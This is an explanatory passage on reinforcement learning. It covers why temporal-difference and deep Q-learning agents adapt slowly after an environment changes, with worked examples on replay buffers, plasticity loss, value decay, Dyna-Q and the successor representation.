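In *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023) used methods from statistical physics to predict whole learning curves for linear TD learning. Earlier theorists had mostly proved convergence or worst-case bounds. To simplify the problem, they treated the features as random draws from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the original features. Their predictions closely matched simulations of an agent wandering around a two-dimensional grid, with radial basis functions as features.

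They expand the correct weights along the eigenvectors of A and order the components from fastest to slowest. A task is well aligned with the features if the fast components contain most of the squared length of the weights. On the grid, a reward function that spread reward over many squares was better aligned than one that concentrated it in a few, and the learner's error fell faster with it. The width of the radial basis functions also affected the speed of learning and the remaining error.

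Bordelon and colleagues analysed learning from scratch, but the same calculation can be applied to an agent that starts from stale values after a change. If only the rewards change and the policy stays fixed, A stays the same, and the error to be removed is the difference between the old and new solutions. How fast the agent adapts therefore depends on how well that difference aligns with the fast components, so an agent that learned a task quickly could still be slow to relearn a small part of it. If the engine weakens, both A and the components change.

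They also found that the error stops falling at a plateau even if the features can represent the correct values exactly. The height of the plateau is roughly proportional to

αγ² / B

where B is the number of independent episodes averaged in each update. Ordinary regression has no such plateau when the targets are free of noise and the features can fit them. In TD learning, randomly sampled transitions keep disturbing the targets. Shrinking the step size over time removes the plateau but slows recovery from any later change. In the mountain-car task, Bordelon and colleagues confirmed that the plateau depended on step size and batch size as predicted. All of this holds for a fixed policy and fixed features, and a Q-learning agent with a neural network has neither.

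### Neural networks can drift towards a lookup table

For networks, we have to measure how far updates spread. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured this on three Atari games. They trained networks on recorded play by a skilled agent and checked how one update changed the TD loss (the squared TD error) at states up to 30 steps earlier or later in the same game. When they trained the network by regression towards good, fixed value estimates, an update usually also reduced the loss at states within about ten steps. With Q-learning, the reduction at nearby states was less than a tenth as large and faded over a shorter distance. With two of the four optimisers they tried, Q-learning updates slightly increased the loss at nearby states.

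Bengio and colleagues base their explanation on the signs of the TD errors. If the gradients at two states point in similar directions, an update at one helps the other only if both TD errors have the same sign. In their example, there are six successive states with no rewards and no discounting. If the estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the TD errors are all +1, so raising one value helps the rest. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors alternate between +1 and −1, and the same update makes half of them worse. They argue that bootstrapping from a flexible network often produces such alternating errors, and that training then reduces the overlap between gradients.

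Several of Bengio and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, nearby states had more similar gradients when the targets relied less on bootstrapping (a λ closer to 1). Networks with both a large overlap and frequently changing signs earned much less reward. Larger networks had less overlap under TD learning but more in image classification. Much of this evidence is correlational, and they say the mechanism is not yet fully explained.

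*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports the same pattern. Value-based agents trained by TD learning updated much like a lookup table, while an update at one state had more effect on other states in networks trained with policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. The paper's explanation is that TD learning removes the non-smooth parts of the error first, so the network develops features that separate states from each other. In the two-state loop, a simple version of this, the difference between the states shrinks by 19.9% per round and the shared error by only 0.1%.

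Neither work tested recovery. If the pattern also holds after a change, a network that has trained for a long time would benefit less from broad generalisation when an engine weakens everywhere, but it would also do less damage when a patch of mud appears. Long training can also affect a network's ability to learn in other ways, such as through plasticity loss.

### When the estimates diverge

With function approximation, Q-learning can also fail to recover at all, because its values may grow without limit. Sutton and Barto call the combination that creates this danger the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping, and training on transitions distributed differently from those of the policy being learned. Any two can be safe without the third, but Q-learning with tile coding or a neural network has all three.

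Their smallest example has two states and one weight, w. The value of the first state is w and the value of the second is 2w. The first leads to the second with a reward of 0. With w = 10, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1,

TD error = 0 + 0.99 × 20 − 10 = 9.8

new w = 10 + 0.1 × 9.8 = 10.98

The update was meant to close the gap between the two states, but it also raised the second state's value from 20 to 21.96, so the next TD error is larger. Each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1) = 1.098, and after 50 updates w is above 1,000. A smaller step size only slows the growth. If γ is below 0.5, w shrinks instead.

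Now suppose the episode ends after the second state with a reward of 0. An update there has a TD error of −2w and multiplies w by 1 − 4α = 0.6. If the agent updates both states on every pass, w shrinks by about a third per pass and approaches the correct value of 0. w grows only if the agent updates the second state less often than about once every five and a half passes. This can happen when the agent learns about one policy from data that another policy produced, including old data from a replay buffer.

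Divergence can occur even when the approximator has enough weights to represent the correct values exactly. In a well-known example by Baird, seven states share eight weights, yet one-step TD learning still diverges at any positive step size. As of 2018, Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning had diverged while the agent followed its own epsilon-greedy policy, but nobody had proved that it could not. They also note that some approximators, such as nearest-neighbour methods, are guaranteed not to diverge because they only average the targets they have seen. Tile coding and neural networks offer no such guarantee.

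### Interpolation and extrapolation

All the methods above estimate values better between inputs the agent has visited (interpolation) than outside the range of those inputs (extrapolation). Suppose an agent fits a straight line to its values at speeds of 1 and 2 m/s, and the value at 1 m/s is correct but the value at 2 m/s is wrong by 0.5. The line is then wrong by 0.25 at 1.5 m/s and by 2 at 5 m/s.

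Approximators extrapolate in different ways. With tile coding, a state that shares no tiles with any visited state keeps its initial or stale value, just as in a table. Radial basis functions behave similarly, except that the effect of an update fades gradually with distance. A network built from the threshold units described earlier is piecewise linear, so its output continues in a straight line far from the training data. After the environment changes, the agent may have to enter regions it has rarely or never visited. For example, the car with the weaker engine has to back further up the slope than before, and its values there may depend largely on updates made at other states.

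These guesses affect the agent's choices, because a greedy agent compares actions it takes often with actions it rarely takes. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, describe a worst case for this comparison. An agent chooses once between a left and a right route, each with two states, and receives no reward before reaching the first state. The approximator forces the first state on each route to have the same value as the second state on the other route.

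| | Correct value of first state | Correct value of second state |
|---|---|---|
| Left route | 0 | −1 |
| Right route | 2 | 3 |

The right route is worth 2 and the left route 0. But when the agent takes the right route, it learns a value of 3 for the second state there, and the first state on the left gets that value too. The left route now appears to be worth 3 and the right route 2, so the agent switches to the left. There it learns the correct values of 0 and −1, and the first state on the right also gets the value of −1. The left route still looks better, so the agent stays with it permanently.

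Exploration does not help. If the agent takes the right route with probability p, the best fit gives the first state on the left a value of 3p and the first state on the right 3p − 1, so the left route always looks better by 1. With slightly different rewards, Young and Sutton's agent switches between the routes forever. These failures do not depend on bootstrapping, so longer returns would not prevent them either. The agent needs features that let it value the two routes separately.

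## Why can deep Q-networks take longer still to re-adapt?

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a Q-learning agent that computes its Q-values with a neural network. To keep training stable, it adds three parts to basic Q-learning. The agent trains on random samples from a replay buffer of past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. A target network, which is an older copy of the main network, supplies the value of the next state in each update. An adaptive optimiser, usually Adam, sets the step size for each weight.

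All three parts make learning steadier by giving the past more influence. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the designers of the first successful Atari agents used large buffers to make a shifting stream of data look roughly fixed. This is a drawback after the environment changes.

### A million old transitions

A replay buffer commonly holds one million transitions, and once it is full, each new transition replaces the oldest. So 100,000 steps after a change, only 10% of the stored transitions come from the new environment, and a random batch of 64 contains about six of these new transitions. At 20 steps per second, an agent needs 83 minutes to take those 100,000 steps and about 14 hours to replace the whole buffer.

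Old and new samples of the same state and action give the network the same input but different targets. No network, however large, can fit both, and training on squared error pulls its output towards their average. If a share f of the samples of charger A is new and its reward has fallen from 10 to 0, the network learns a value of 10(1 − f). After 100,000 visits, f is 0.1 and the learned value is 9, which is wrong in both the old and the new environment.

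The table uses the earlier example of the robot with four chargers, where A gives 10 and B gives 8. Its figures are calculated assuming that each visit adds one transition to a full buffer and that the network always fits the current average exactly.

| Change | Visits before the robot switches: Q-table, α = 0.1 | Network, buffer of 1,000,000 | Network, buffer of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falls from 10 to 0 | 3 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
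| A falls from 10 to 6 | 8 | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| B rises from 8 to 12 | 280 | 500,000 | 5,000 |

With a Q-table, the robot responded to a drop in A much sooner than to an equally large improvement in B. The delay is the same for both changes when the robot uses a buffer, because it still collects new samples of A 37 times as fast as samples of B, but the buffer also holds 37 times as many old samples of A for the new ones to outweigh.

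Averaging old and new samples slows relearning even more when the next state has changed, because the new target then bootstraps from the same wrong value. Suppose the robot is on square B in front of the pallets, and one in ten stored transitions is an old one from B into the dock. The old samples have a target of 10, and the new ones have a target of 0.9 times the current estimate. Replay also keeps lowering the value of backing out, so the robot does not leave until nearly 90% of the samples for the move toward the dock are new. That takes about 470,000 collisions, or six and a half hours at 20 per second, compared with 21 collisions for a Q-table with α = 0.1.

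Most of the buffer may still be correct, though, because the agent stores rewards and next states rather than values, and recomputes the targets whenever it replays a transition. If the reward at the end of the ten-square corridor disappears, the transitions from the other nine squares remain accurate. Replaying them updates the values of those squares without the agent having to travel the corridor again, much as prioritised sweeping does. Replay therefore delays the agent in learning that the reward has gone, but speeds up the spread of that change to earlier squares.

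### What a smaller buffer costs

With 10,000 transitions, the buffer's contents are replaced in about eight minutes. Sampling uniformly from the last N transitions is like taking a plain average over them, so buffer size trades noise against speed of adaptation much as step size does. For an action that the agent takes on every step, an average over a million samples has the same noise as a constant step size of about 0.000002, and an average over 10,000 samples matches a step size of 0.0002.

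But a small buffer holds few samples of anything rare. If the robot chooses charger B on 2.5% of visits, a buffer of 10,000 contains about 250 samples of that choice. In an environment with many states, some states will drop out of the buffer. Updates to other states can then change the missing states' values through interference, and the buffer has no samples to correct the errors. Recent transitions also resemble each other, so the batches are less varied.

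Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found in simulation that periodically emptying the replay buffer badly hurt performance. Their tasks never changed, so the discarded data was still good. After a change, some of the old data would be misleading, and the best buffer size would depend on how often the environment changes and how much of it changes each time.

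Prioritised replay, which picks transitions with large TD errors more often, only partly helps. Right after a change, the new transitions have the large errors. Once the network starts to fit them, the errors on outdated transitions become large too, so the agent also replays those more often.

### The target network and the optimiser

The target network delays the spread of a change from one state to the next. In the ten-square corridor, the agent can't lower its estimate for square 2 to reflect square 1's lost value until it refreshes the target network, and the change can't reach square 10 until the ninth refresh. If the agent refreshes the target network every 600 steps, that takes at least 5,400 steps.

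Stale values take longer to correct in loops. In the loop between X and Y with γ = 0.99, even perfect training between refreshes lowers the stale value by only 1% per refresh, so it takes 69 refreshes, or 41,400 steps, to fall from 10 to below 5. Some agents instead move the copy a little towards the current network at every step. If it moves 0.5% of the way each time, it lags by about 200 steps. Replacing a large buffer takes longer than any of these delays.

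With its usual settings, the Adam optimizer averages gradients over roughly the last 10 updates, but it scales its steps using an average of squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000. Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at 1 and jumps to 10 after a change. The first average catches up much faster than the second, so after 17 updates the weight is taking steps about five times their normal size. The steps return to normal if the gradient stays at 10 long enough. If the gradient then falls back to 1, the steps are still only 16% of their normal size after 1,000 updates.

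*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), describes the same mismatch when the agent refreshes its target network and reports that it can make training diverge. One fix clears both of Adam's averages at every refresh, and another, Adam-Rel, resets only Adam's step count. Nikishin and colleagues reinitialised parts of the network and found that also clearing the optimiser's state made almost no difference, because the averages recovered quickly. That recovery takes about a thousand updates, which is short compared with the time needed to replace hundreds of thousands of outdated transitions.

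### Letting old values decay

An agent can also discard old values deliberately. In *Space-sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues propose this for a controller that has only one machine to learn from and whose machine may change at any step without notice. They took the idea from models of animal behaviour. Ito and Doya (2009), who studied rats, and Beron and colleagues (2022), who studied mice, used versions of Q-learning in which the value of every action the animal did not take decays towards a baseline b:

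Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η b

Here η is the forgetting rate. The models dealt with simple choices, mostly with a single state. Störck and colleagues extend the rule to larger problems by drawing states at random from the whole state space, visited or not, and decaying the values of all actions in them. For a DQN, they add a term to the training loss that pulls the network's outputs at the sampled states towards (1 − η) times the target network's values, plus ηb. The agent needs no rewards or transitions from these states.

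They prove a bound for the tabular version. Suppose the correct value of a pair changes by at most Δ per step, the agent last updated the pair τ steps ago with an error of ε₀, and the decay has acted on it at every step since. Then its error now is at most

(1 − (1 − η)^τ) D + (1 − η)^τ (|ε₀| + Δτ)

where D is the distance between the baseline and the correct value. The formula is a weighted average of two errors, the one the agent would make by believing the baseline and the one it might make by keeping the old estimate. The bound is therefore smallest if the agent forgets completely when the second error is larger, and not at all when the first is. An agent rarely knows which is larger, so in practice η lies in between. With any such η, a value that the agent never updates again ends up at b.

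If an estimate of 8 was exactly right (b = 0) and Δ = 0.01, the bound favours forgetting it after 800 steps, even if the correct value is still 8. This is because the bound allows for the worst drift that could have happened. It does not measure how soon the agent behaves well again.

The choice of baseline matters a lot for the charger robot. Suppose b = 0, η = 0.015, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, and the decay acts after every visit. On average, A's value then settles near 8.6 and the neglected charger B's near 1.1. If A's reward falls to 6, A's value drops to about 5.2, but the robot stays with A because B's value has decayed so far, even though B still gives 8. Plain Q-learning would have switched to B. With b = 12, the values of neglected chargers would instead rise until the robot tried them again, which helps it find improvements but loses reward when there are none.

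### Six changing simulations

Störck and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments, with ten runs in each. In three of them, one physical quantity drifted in small random steps: the force that balances a pole on a cart, the mountain car's engine power, or the mass of a cart under an inverted pendulum. In two versions of a lunar lander, the correct landing pad switched about eight times in a million steps. In ChooseBox, the agent had to pick up one of two boxes, and the correct box changed every 500,000 steps.

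They added value decay to DQN where actions were discrete and to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a related method that also learns from a buffer, where they were continuous. They compared it with the following alternatives:

- periodic resets of the network's weights, with the buffer kept
- a penalty that pulls weights towards their initial values
- PPO, a policy-gradient method
- an agent that stopped learning early

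PPO trains only on fresh data, so it has no replay buffer that could become outdated. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) explain in *Position* that policy-gradient methods need fresh data because data from an earlier policy no longer gives accurate gradients.

| Mean reward per episode over training | DQN or SAC | With value decay | Resets | Pull to initial weights | PPO | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
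| Pole on a cart (DQN) | 98.9 | 394.3 | 213.8 | 108.3 | 475.5 | 48.7 |
| Mountain car (DQN) | −187.3 | −177.3 | −187.3 | −171.9 | −147.8 | −200.0 |
| Inverted pendulum (SAC) | 945.0 | 984.1 | 911.0 | 901.1 | 860.1 | 390.2 |
| Lander, discrete (DQN) | −280.6 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 24.1 | −110.9 |
| Lander, continuous (SAC) | −25.7 | −0.3 | −4.1 | 1.5 | −0.2 | −37.0 |
| ChooseBox (DQN) | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

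Value decay beat the plain agent and the resets in all six environments, and beat pulling the weights toward their initial values in four. PPO had the highest score in three, but its reward on the pendulum dropped sharply late in training and it failed to learn ChooseBox. Value decay had an average rank of 2.0 and PPO 2.3, and the differences in rank were not statistically significant. On the discrete lander, the DQN that kept learning did much worse than the one that had stopped.

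In ChooseBox, for example, the DQN's buffer held a million transitions, and the right box changed every 500,000 steps. After the first change, the share of the buffer recorded under the current rule rose from zero to half. At the second change the first rule came back, and every new transition pushed out an old one recorded under the same rule, so the share stayed at half until training ended.

I don't think the whole gain comes from faster recovery, because value decay still beat the plain agents in every environment except ChooseBox when Störck and colleagues repeated the test without any changes. Value decay may also help by limiting overestimation. No correct value in the mountain-car task is above −1, but the plain DQN assigned very large positive values to states around the goal. Double DQN, a variant designed to reduce overestimation, still reached about 6,000. With value decay and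 b = 0, the values stayed within a few tens. The baseline of 0 also made unvisited states look attractive, as the optimistic starting values described earlier did. When the engine weakened and the usual swing no longer reached the top, the car explored those states and found longer swings that did.

The method also needs a way to generate realistic states. This is easy for a robot arm with known joint limits. For ChooseBox, most random inputs would have been meaningless, so the researchers had to use the simulator to produce the 2,016 possible arrangements of agent and boxes. Realistic camera images are even harder to generate, and random samples cover very little of a high-dimensional space. The designer also has to choose η, b and the number of sampled states, which the researchers did by trying a few values.

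### When the network itself stops learning

An agent with a clean buffer can still recover slowly if its network has lost plasticity, which means the ability to learn new targets. Klein and colleagues define plasticity loss by comparing two networks on the latest task:

plasticity loss = (error of the old network after training on it) − (error of a fresh network after the same training)

If the old network ends with an error of 0.5 and the fresh one with 0.2, the plasticity loss is 0.3. Plasticity loss is different from forgetting, in which a network loses answers it once had. A network can forget everything about Monday's corridor and still learn Tuesday's quickly. It is also different from the problem of stale data, because both networks train on the same correct examples. Plasticity loss can occur even when the environment never changes, because the agent's policy and bootstrapped targets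 keep changing during training.

Abbas and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration with value-based agents. They trained Rainbow, an improved DQN, on five Atari games in rotation, switching games every 20 million frames and keeping the weights and the buffer each time. Some experiments ran for two billion frames. Rainbow did fairly well on its first visit to each game. In most games it then learned more slowly and finished with a lower score on each return, until it no longer improved at all during a visit.

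Forgetting alone can't explain this, because Rainbow eventually did worse than an agent would if it started every visit knowing nothing. The researchers estimated that baseline by repeating the score from each game's first visit, rather than by running such an agent. Stale data is not a good explanation either, since a buffer of one million frames is fully replaced in the first twentieth of a visit. The researchers had only five runs per experiment and say their results show that this failure can happen, not that it always does.

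The same researchers did not always find a loss of plasticity. When they trained Rainbow on variants of a single game in rotation, it lost plasticity in Breakout but hardly any in Space Invaders, and in Freeway it recovered faster on later visits. The worst Breakout variants changed what the player could do, for example by letting the player catch the ball.

Nikishin and colleagues tested more directly whether poor learning came from the network or its data, using a task that never changed. They trained a SAC agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run, with nine updates per step, and it performed badly. A freshly initialised agent given the same buffer learned quickly, so the data was good enough but the old network could not learn from it. In another test, they let an agent make 100,000 updates on its first 100 transitions. It had not recovered after almost a million more transitions.

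This limits how much training more often on each new transition can speed up recovery. The original DQN made one update every four steps. More updates per step extract more from scarce new data, but they also repeat the old data more often. Klein and colleagues conclude that frequent updates probably amplify plasticity loss without being its main cause, because agents that update at ordinary rates also lose plasticity.

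### What goes wrong inside the network?

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for each consists largely of correlations.

**Inactive units.** The threshold units described earlier (ReLUs) pass no gradient while their output is 0, so the weights leading into them can't change. In the Atari rotation, Abbas and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the units in the last hidden layers were still active late in training. By the tenth visit to the game Alien, the weights changed only 20% as much as on the first visit, although the errors had grown. In an agent that played only Alien, the figure was 75%.

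They then replaced the ReLU with the CReLU, which gives two outputs, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so that one of them is active unless x is exactly 0. With this change, Rainbow matched or beat the restarting agent in all five games. It did no better than the original when trained on only one game, so the CReLU seems to have helped by preserving plasticity rather than by being a better unit in general. The agent still forgot each game and had to relearn it on every visit. Klein and colleagues add that plasticity loss still occurs with many other kinds of unit, so inactive units may be a symptom of a deeper problem.

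As a value-based agent improves, it has to predict larger returns, which can make its network's weights grow. Networks tend to encode a large average target in their weights, and large errors produce large gradients that increase the weights further. Large weights can make units permanently inactive and training unstable. Juliani and Ash also linked growing weights to worse learning in PPO, so the problem is not confined to value-based agents. Penalising large weights could test whether their growth impairs learning, but Klein and colleagues report that such penalties often interfere with the training of value-based agents.

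The curvature of the loss describes how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. If it is very high in some directions, a normal step overshoots. Another proposal is that networks lose plasticity when curvature disappears in most directions, because training can then make progress in only a few. Lee and colleagues tested whether high curvature was the problem by using an optimiser that seeks flatter regions on Atari games. It lowered the curvature, but agents with periodic resets earned more reward even though their curvature was much higher, so high curvature can't be the whole explanation.

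The last hidden layer of a deep Q-network turns each state into a list of features. The layer's effective rank, or feature rank, is roughly the number of independent directions these lists use. If a layer with 512 features uses only ten directions, it has to represent many different states in nearly the same way, so updating the value of one also changes the values of the others. Several groups have found low rank in agents that perform poorly. But in a large study of agents trained on fixed data, the link between rank and performance depended on the learning rate and the type of unit, and only a very low rank was a reliable sign of poor performance.

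It is also unclear whether the harm comes from changes in the network's inputs, caused by new images, or from changes in its targets, caused by new rewards and bootstrapping. Sokar and colleagues found inactive units even in agents trained on a fixed dataset, which suggests that changing targets are the cause. Elsayed and Mahmood argue that new targets should require changes only in the output layer, so new inputs are the more likely cause. Linear approximators such as tile coding do not seem to have the problem.

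### Resets and other remedies

Nikishin and colleagues proposed reinitialising some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. On 26 Atari games with little training data, this raised the typical score from 0.380 to 0.478, on a scale where a human scores 1.0. On simulated movement tasks, scores rose from 501 to 656 for SAC and from 569 to 762 for DrQ, which learns from images. Performance dropped after every reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, because the new layers could train on everything in the buffer.

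None of these tasks changed, and I think that matters more than the size of the gains. After a change, a reset agent that trains on its old buffer will first relearn the old environment. Emptying the buffer avoids this but leaves the agent with almost nothing to learn from. This may partly explain why resets did only moderately well in the six changing simulations.

More selective methods reset only the units that contribute little. Dohare and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, continual backpropagation. As Klein and colleagues describe it, the algorithm scores each unit after every update by its activity and the size of its weights, then replaces a small share of the lowest-scoring units in each layer. The new units get fresh incoming weights, and their outgoing weights are set to zero so that they don't disturb the network's output at first. The algorithm also clears their optimiser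 state and protects them from another reset for a while.

Dohare and colleagues tested plasticity in both supervised and reinforcement learning. In the supervised test, a network learned to tell apart one pair of image classes after another. The reinforcement learning test used simulated robots in changing conditions. The supervised test isolates the network, because the learner receives correct labels and doesn't bootstrap or choose its own data, so it is good evidence about plasticity but weak evidence about how long a Q-learning agent takes to recover.

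Continual backpropagation needs a lot of memory and computation. ReDo needs less because it checks for nearly inactive units only from time to time. It helped DQN substantially on Atari games but helped SAC less.

*Forager* (2026) compares agents in a small simulated world where the task switches and each agent can see only part of the world. All the agents already used layer normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a layer's units so that they stay centred near 0 and few units become permanently inactive.

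| Remedy | DQN (value-based) | PPO (policy gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| CReLU | Better | Not tested |
| ReDo | Better | Not tested |
| Pull weights to their initial values | Better | Prevented plasticity loss |
| Pull weights to zero | No significant gain | Largely prevented it |
| Shrink weights and add fresh random ones | No significant gain | Largely prevented it |

The DQN in this test had not lost much plasticity, and the successful remedies mainly made it adapt faster after each switch. Faster adaptation is more useful evidence about recovery than a higher final score on a fixed task. It is still unclear which remedy to use, because pulling weights toward their initial values helped here but raised the DQN's reward only from 98.9 to 108.3 in the drifting pole simulation, where value decay raised it to 394.3. Stale values may have been the bigger problem in that simulation.

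Klein and colleagues find that general-purpose methods such as layer normalisation often do better than methods designed to preserve plasticity, although nobody has established why they work.

Plasticity injection, one of the remedies in the survey, can also help an operator find out whether the network is causing the delay. It freezes the network's last layers and creates two identical, newly initialized copies of them. The output of one copy is added to the Q-values and the output of the other is subtracted, so the Q-values don't change at first. The agent then trains only the copy whose output is added. If performance rises markedly, the old layers were limiting it. If not, the operator should check how much of the buffer predates the change and whether the agent is still exploring.

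## Do agents that learn a model of the environment adapt faster?

A Q-table stores the estimated value of each action in each state, but not the rewards and transitions behind those values. When pallets close the short corridor, nothing in the table links the junction's value to the one transition that changed, so the agent has to correct each affected value through new experience. A model records the reward and next state that follow each action. Once the agent has corrected the model's entry for the blocked corridor, it can recompute every value that depends on that entry without moving.

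In the pallet example, a Q-learning agent with α = 0.1 hit the pallets 21 times before it first backed out. An agent with a model needs only one collision. It records that driving forward from B leaves it on B with no reward. It then recomputes its values, gets 4.78 for driving forward and 5.31 for backing out, and goes straight to the long route. This assumes that the model already covers the long route and that the agent can finish the calculation before its next move.

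### Dyna-Q, step by step

Dyna-Q adds a model to Q-learning. In Sutton and Barto's version, the agent does the following on every move:

1. It chooses an action with the epsilon-greedy rule.
2. It takes the action and observes the reward and the next state.
3. It makes the usual Q-learning update.
4. It writes the reward and next state into the model, replacing whatever the model held for that state and action.
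5. It picks a random state it has visited and a random action it has tried there, looks up the result in the model, and makes the same Q-learning update as if the move had just happened. It repeats this step n times.

Without steps 4 and 5, this is ordinary Q-learning. Sutton and Barto tested the effect of these steps in a simulated maze with 47 states, using α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. The agent without planning took about 25 episodes to find the best route, although they had chosen α and ε to suit it. With n = 5 the agent took about five episodes, and with n = 50 it took three.

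The random choice in step 5 becomes inefficient in a large environment. In a warehouse with 1,000 squares and four actions, 50 updates per move reach a given state-action pair only once every 80 moves on average. Prioritised sweeping uses the same number of updates more effectively.

Overwriting the old entry in step 4 works only if each action always has the same result. If results are random, the model has to average them, so the step-size problem also applies to learning the model.

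### A blocked path and a new shortcut

Dyna-Q was one of the two agents in Sutton and Barto's blocking maze, the simulation described at the start, in which the short path closes at step 1,000 of 3,000. Dyna-Q recovered because its model was too optimistic. Its plan led it to the exact place where the model was wrong, and it corrected the model when the move failed. Both agents planned, so we can't tell from this result how much faster they recovered than plain Q-learning would have.

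In the shortcut maze, the best path at first ran around the left side of a barrier. After 3,000 of 6,000 steps, Sutton and Barto opened a shorter path on the right and left the old one intact. Dyna-Q never switched to the shorter path, because its old route still worked as the model predicted and so produced no errors to learn from. Its plans kept it away from the right side, and random exploration was very unlikely to take it all the way to the opening.

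The robot in the earlier example of the reopened corridor had the same difficulty, and even one successful trip was not enough to change its behaviour. With a model, one success would be enough because the robot could replay it in memory, but it would still have to wait for that first success.

An agent that learns a neural-network model can also miss a new shortcut, as Balloch (2024) found in simulations for *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*. He tested Dreamer, which trains its policy on experience imagined with such a model, in small grid worlds. Dreamer adapted faster than PPO, the policy-gradient method from the previous section, when a different key began to open a door and when lava became harmful. But when lava became safe to cross, Dreamer never found the shortcut this opened. PPO found it, as did WorldCloner, an agent that learns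 its model as symbolic rules.

### The Dyna-Q+ bonus

Dyna-Q+ gives the agent a reason to check old facts. For every state-action pair, it counts the time steps τ since the agent last tried that pair in the real environment. In planning updates, it replaces the modelled reward r with

r + κ√τ

where κ is a small constant. Sutton and Barto also let the agent plan with actions it has never tried. Until it tries one, the model assumes that the action leads back to the same state with no reward.

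Because the bonus enters the values, it spreads back to earlier states like any other reward. The agent can therefore plan a long trip to test something far away. Suppose the robot has not tried any move in the closed corridor for τ steps. According to its model, driving forward from B leads back to B, and an imagined move does not reset τ, so in planning the robot can collect the same bonus again and again. With γ = 0.9 and enough planning, entering the corridor is then worth

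κ√τ / (1 − γ) = 10κ√τ

This exceeds the 6.56 for the long way once κ√τ passes 0.656. With κ = 0.01, that takes about 4,300 moves, or fewer than 900 trips if each trip has at least five moves. If the pallets are still there, the collision resets τ to 0 and the bonus for that move disappears. If they have gone, the agent corrects its model and updates its value estimates through planning.

Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut in Sutton and Barto's maze. It also did better than Dyna-Q before the change, probably because the bonus sped up its early exploration, but this lead shrank slightly as it kept testing a maze that had not changed. The robot would likewise keep driving into walls it had not touched for a long time. A smaller κ reduces this repeated testing but delays the discovery of real changes, because the waiting time grows with 1/κ². With κ = 0.001, the robot would wait about 430,000 moves.

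In one exercise, Sutton and Barto propose adding the bonus only when the agent chooses an action, and leaving it out of the values. The robot would then test neglected actions in the squares it passes through, but it would no longer head from the junction to B to try an untested action there.

### The successor representation

There is a compromise between storing values and storing a full model. The successor representation, which *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits to Dayan, splits each value into two parts. One part, M(s, s′), is the expected discounted number of future visits to state s′ when the agent starts in s and follows its current policy. The other is the reward R(s′) in each state. The value is

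V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

with the sum running over all states s′. Suppose a hall leads to a passage and the passage leads to a dock, where the trip ends. Being at the dock earns 10, the other two states earn 0, and γ is 0.9.

| Starting in | Expected visits to hall | To passage | To dock | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| Passage | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Dock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

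If the reward at the dock falls to 4, the agent has to relearn only that number. The value of the hall then becomes 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 at once, even if the agent has not returned to the hall. *Reward Bases* describes this as instantaneous revaluation.

Suppose instead that the reward stays at 10, but the passage now leads out of the building, where the trip ends with no reward. The robot starts a few trips in the passage and learns that it no longer reaches the dock from there. The hall's row still contains 0.81 visits to the dock, so the hall's value stays at 8.1 when it should be 0.

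The agent can correct the row by temporal-difference learning. Each time the robot moves from the hall to the passage, the agent shifts the hall's row a fraction α of the way towards one visit to the hall plus γ times the passage's row. With α = 0.1, the first update lowers the hall's value to 7.29. The effect of a changed transition therefore spreads back one state at a time, as in Q-learning.

| Change seen only at the dock or in the passage | Correct value of the hall | Q-learning | Successor representation | Full model |
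|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock's reward falls to 4 | 3.24 | 8.1 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Passage no longer leads to the dock | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |

The expected visits also depend on the policy. If the passage has a side room that the robot never enters, the hall's row shows zero expected visits to that room. A reward of 20 there would make the hall worth 16.2, but the successor representation would still give 8.1. A full model that includes the door to the room would give 16.2.

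### People and changed transitions

Psychologists have used the difference between the two kinds of change to study how people plan. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes one such task. Participants first learn two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. They then see each sequence starting from the second picture. In one condition, the two rewards have changed places. In the other, the third pictures have changed places, and each keeps its old reward. Finally, the participants choose between the two first pictures, which they have not seen since the change.

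Both changes reverse the correct choice. A full model handles both, but the successor representation handles only the first. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people also have difficulty when the transitions change.

This fits the successor representation, but it does not prove that people use one. A person with a full model who learned rewards faster than transitions could show the same pattern. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulated a learner of this kind, with a step size of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. After one observation, this learner corrects 90% of the error in a reward estimate and 30% of the error in a transition estimate.

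### A test for model-based adaptation

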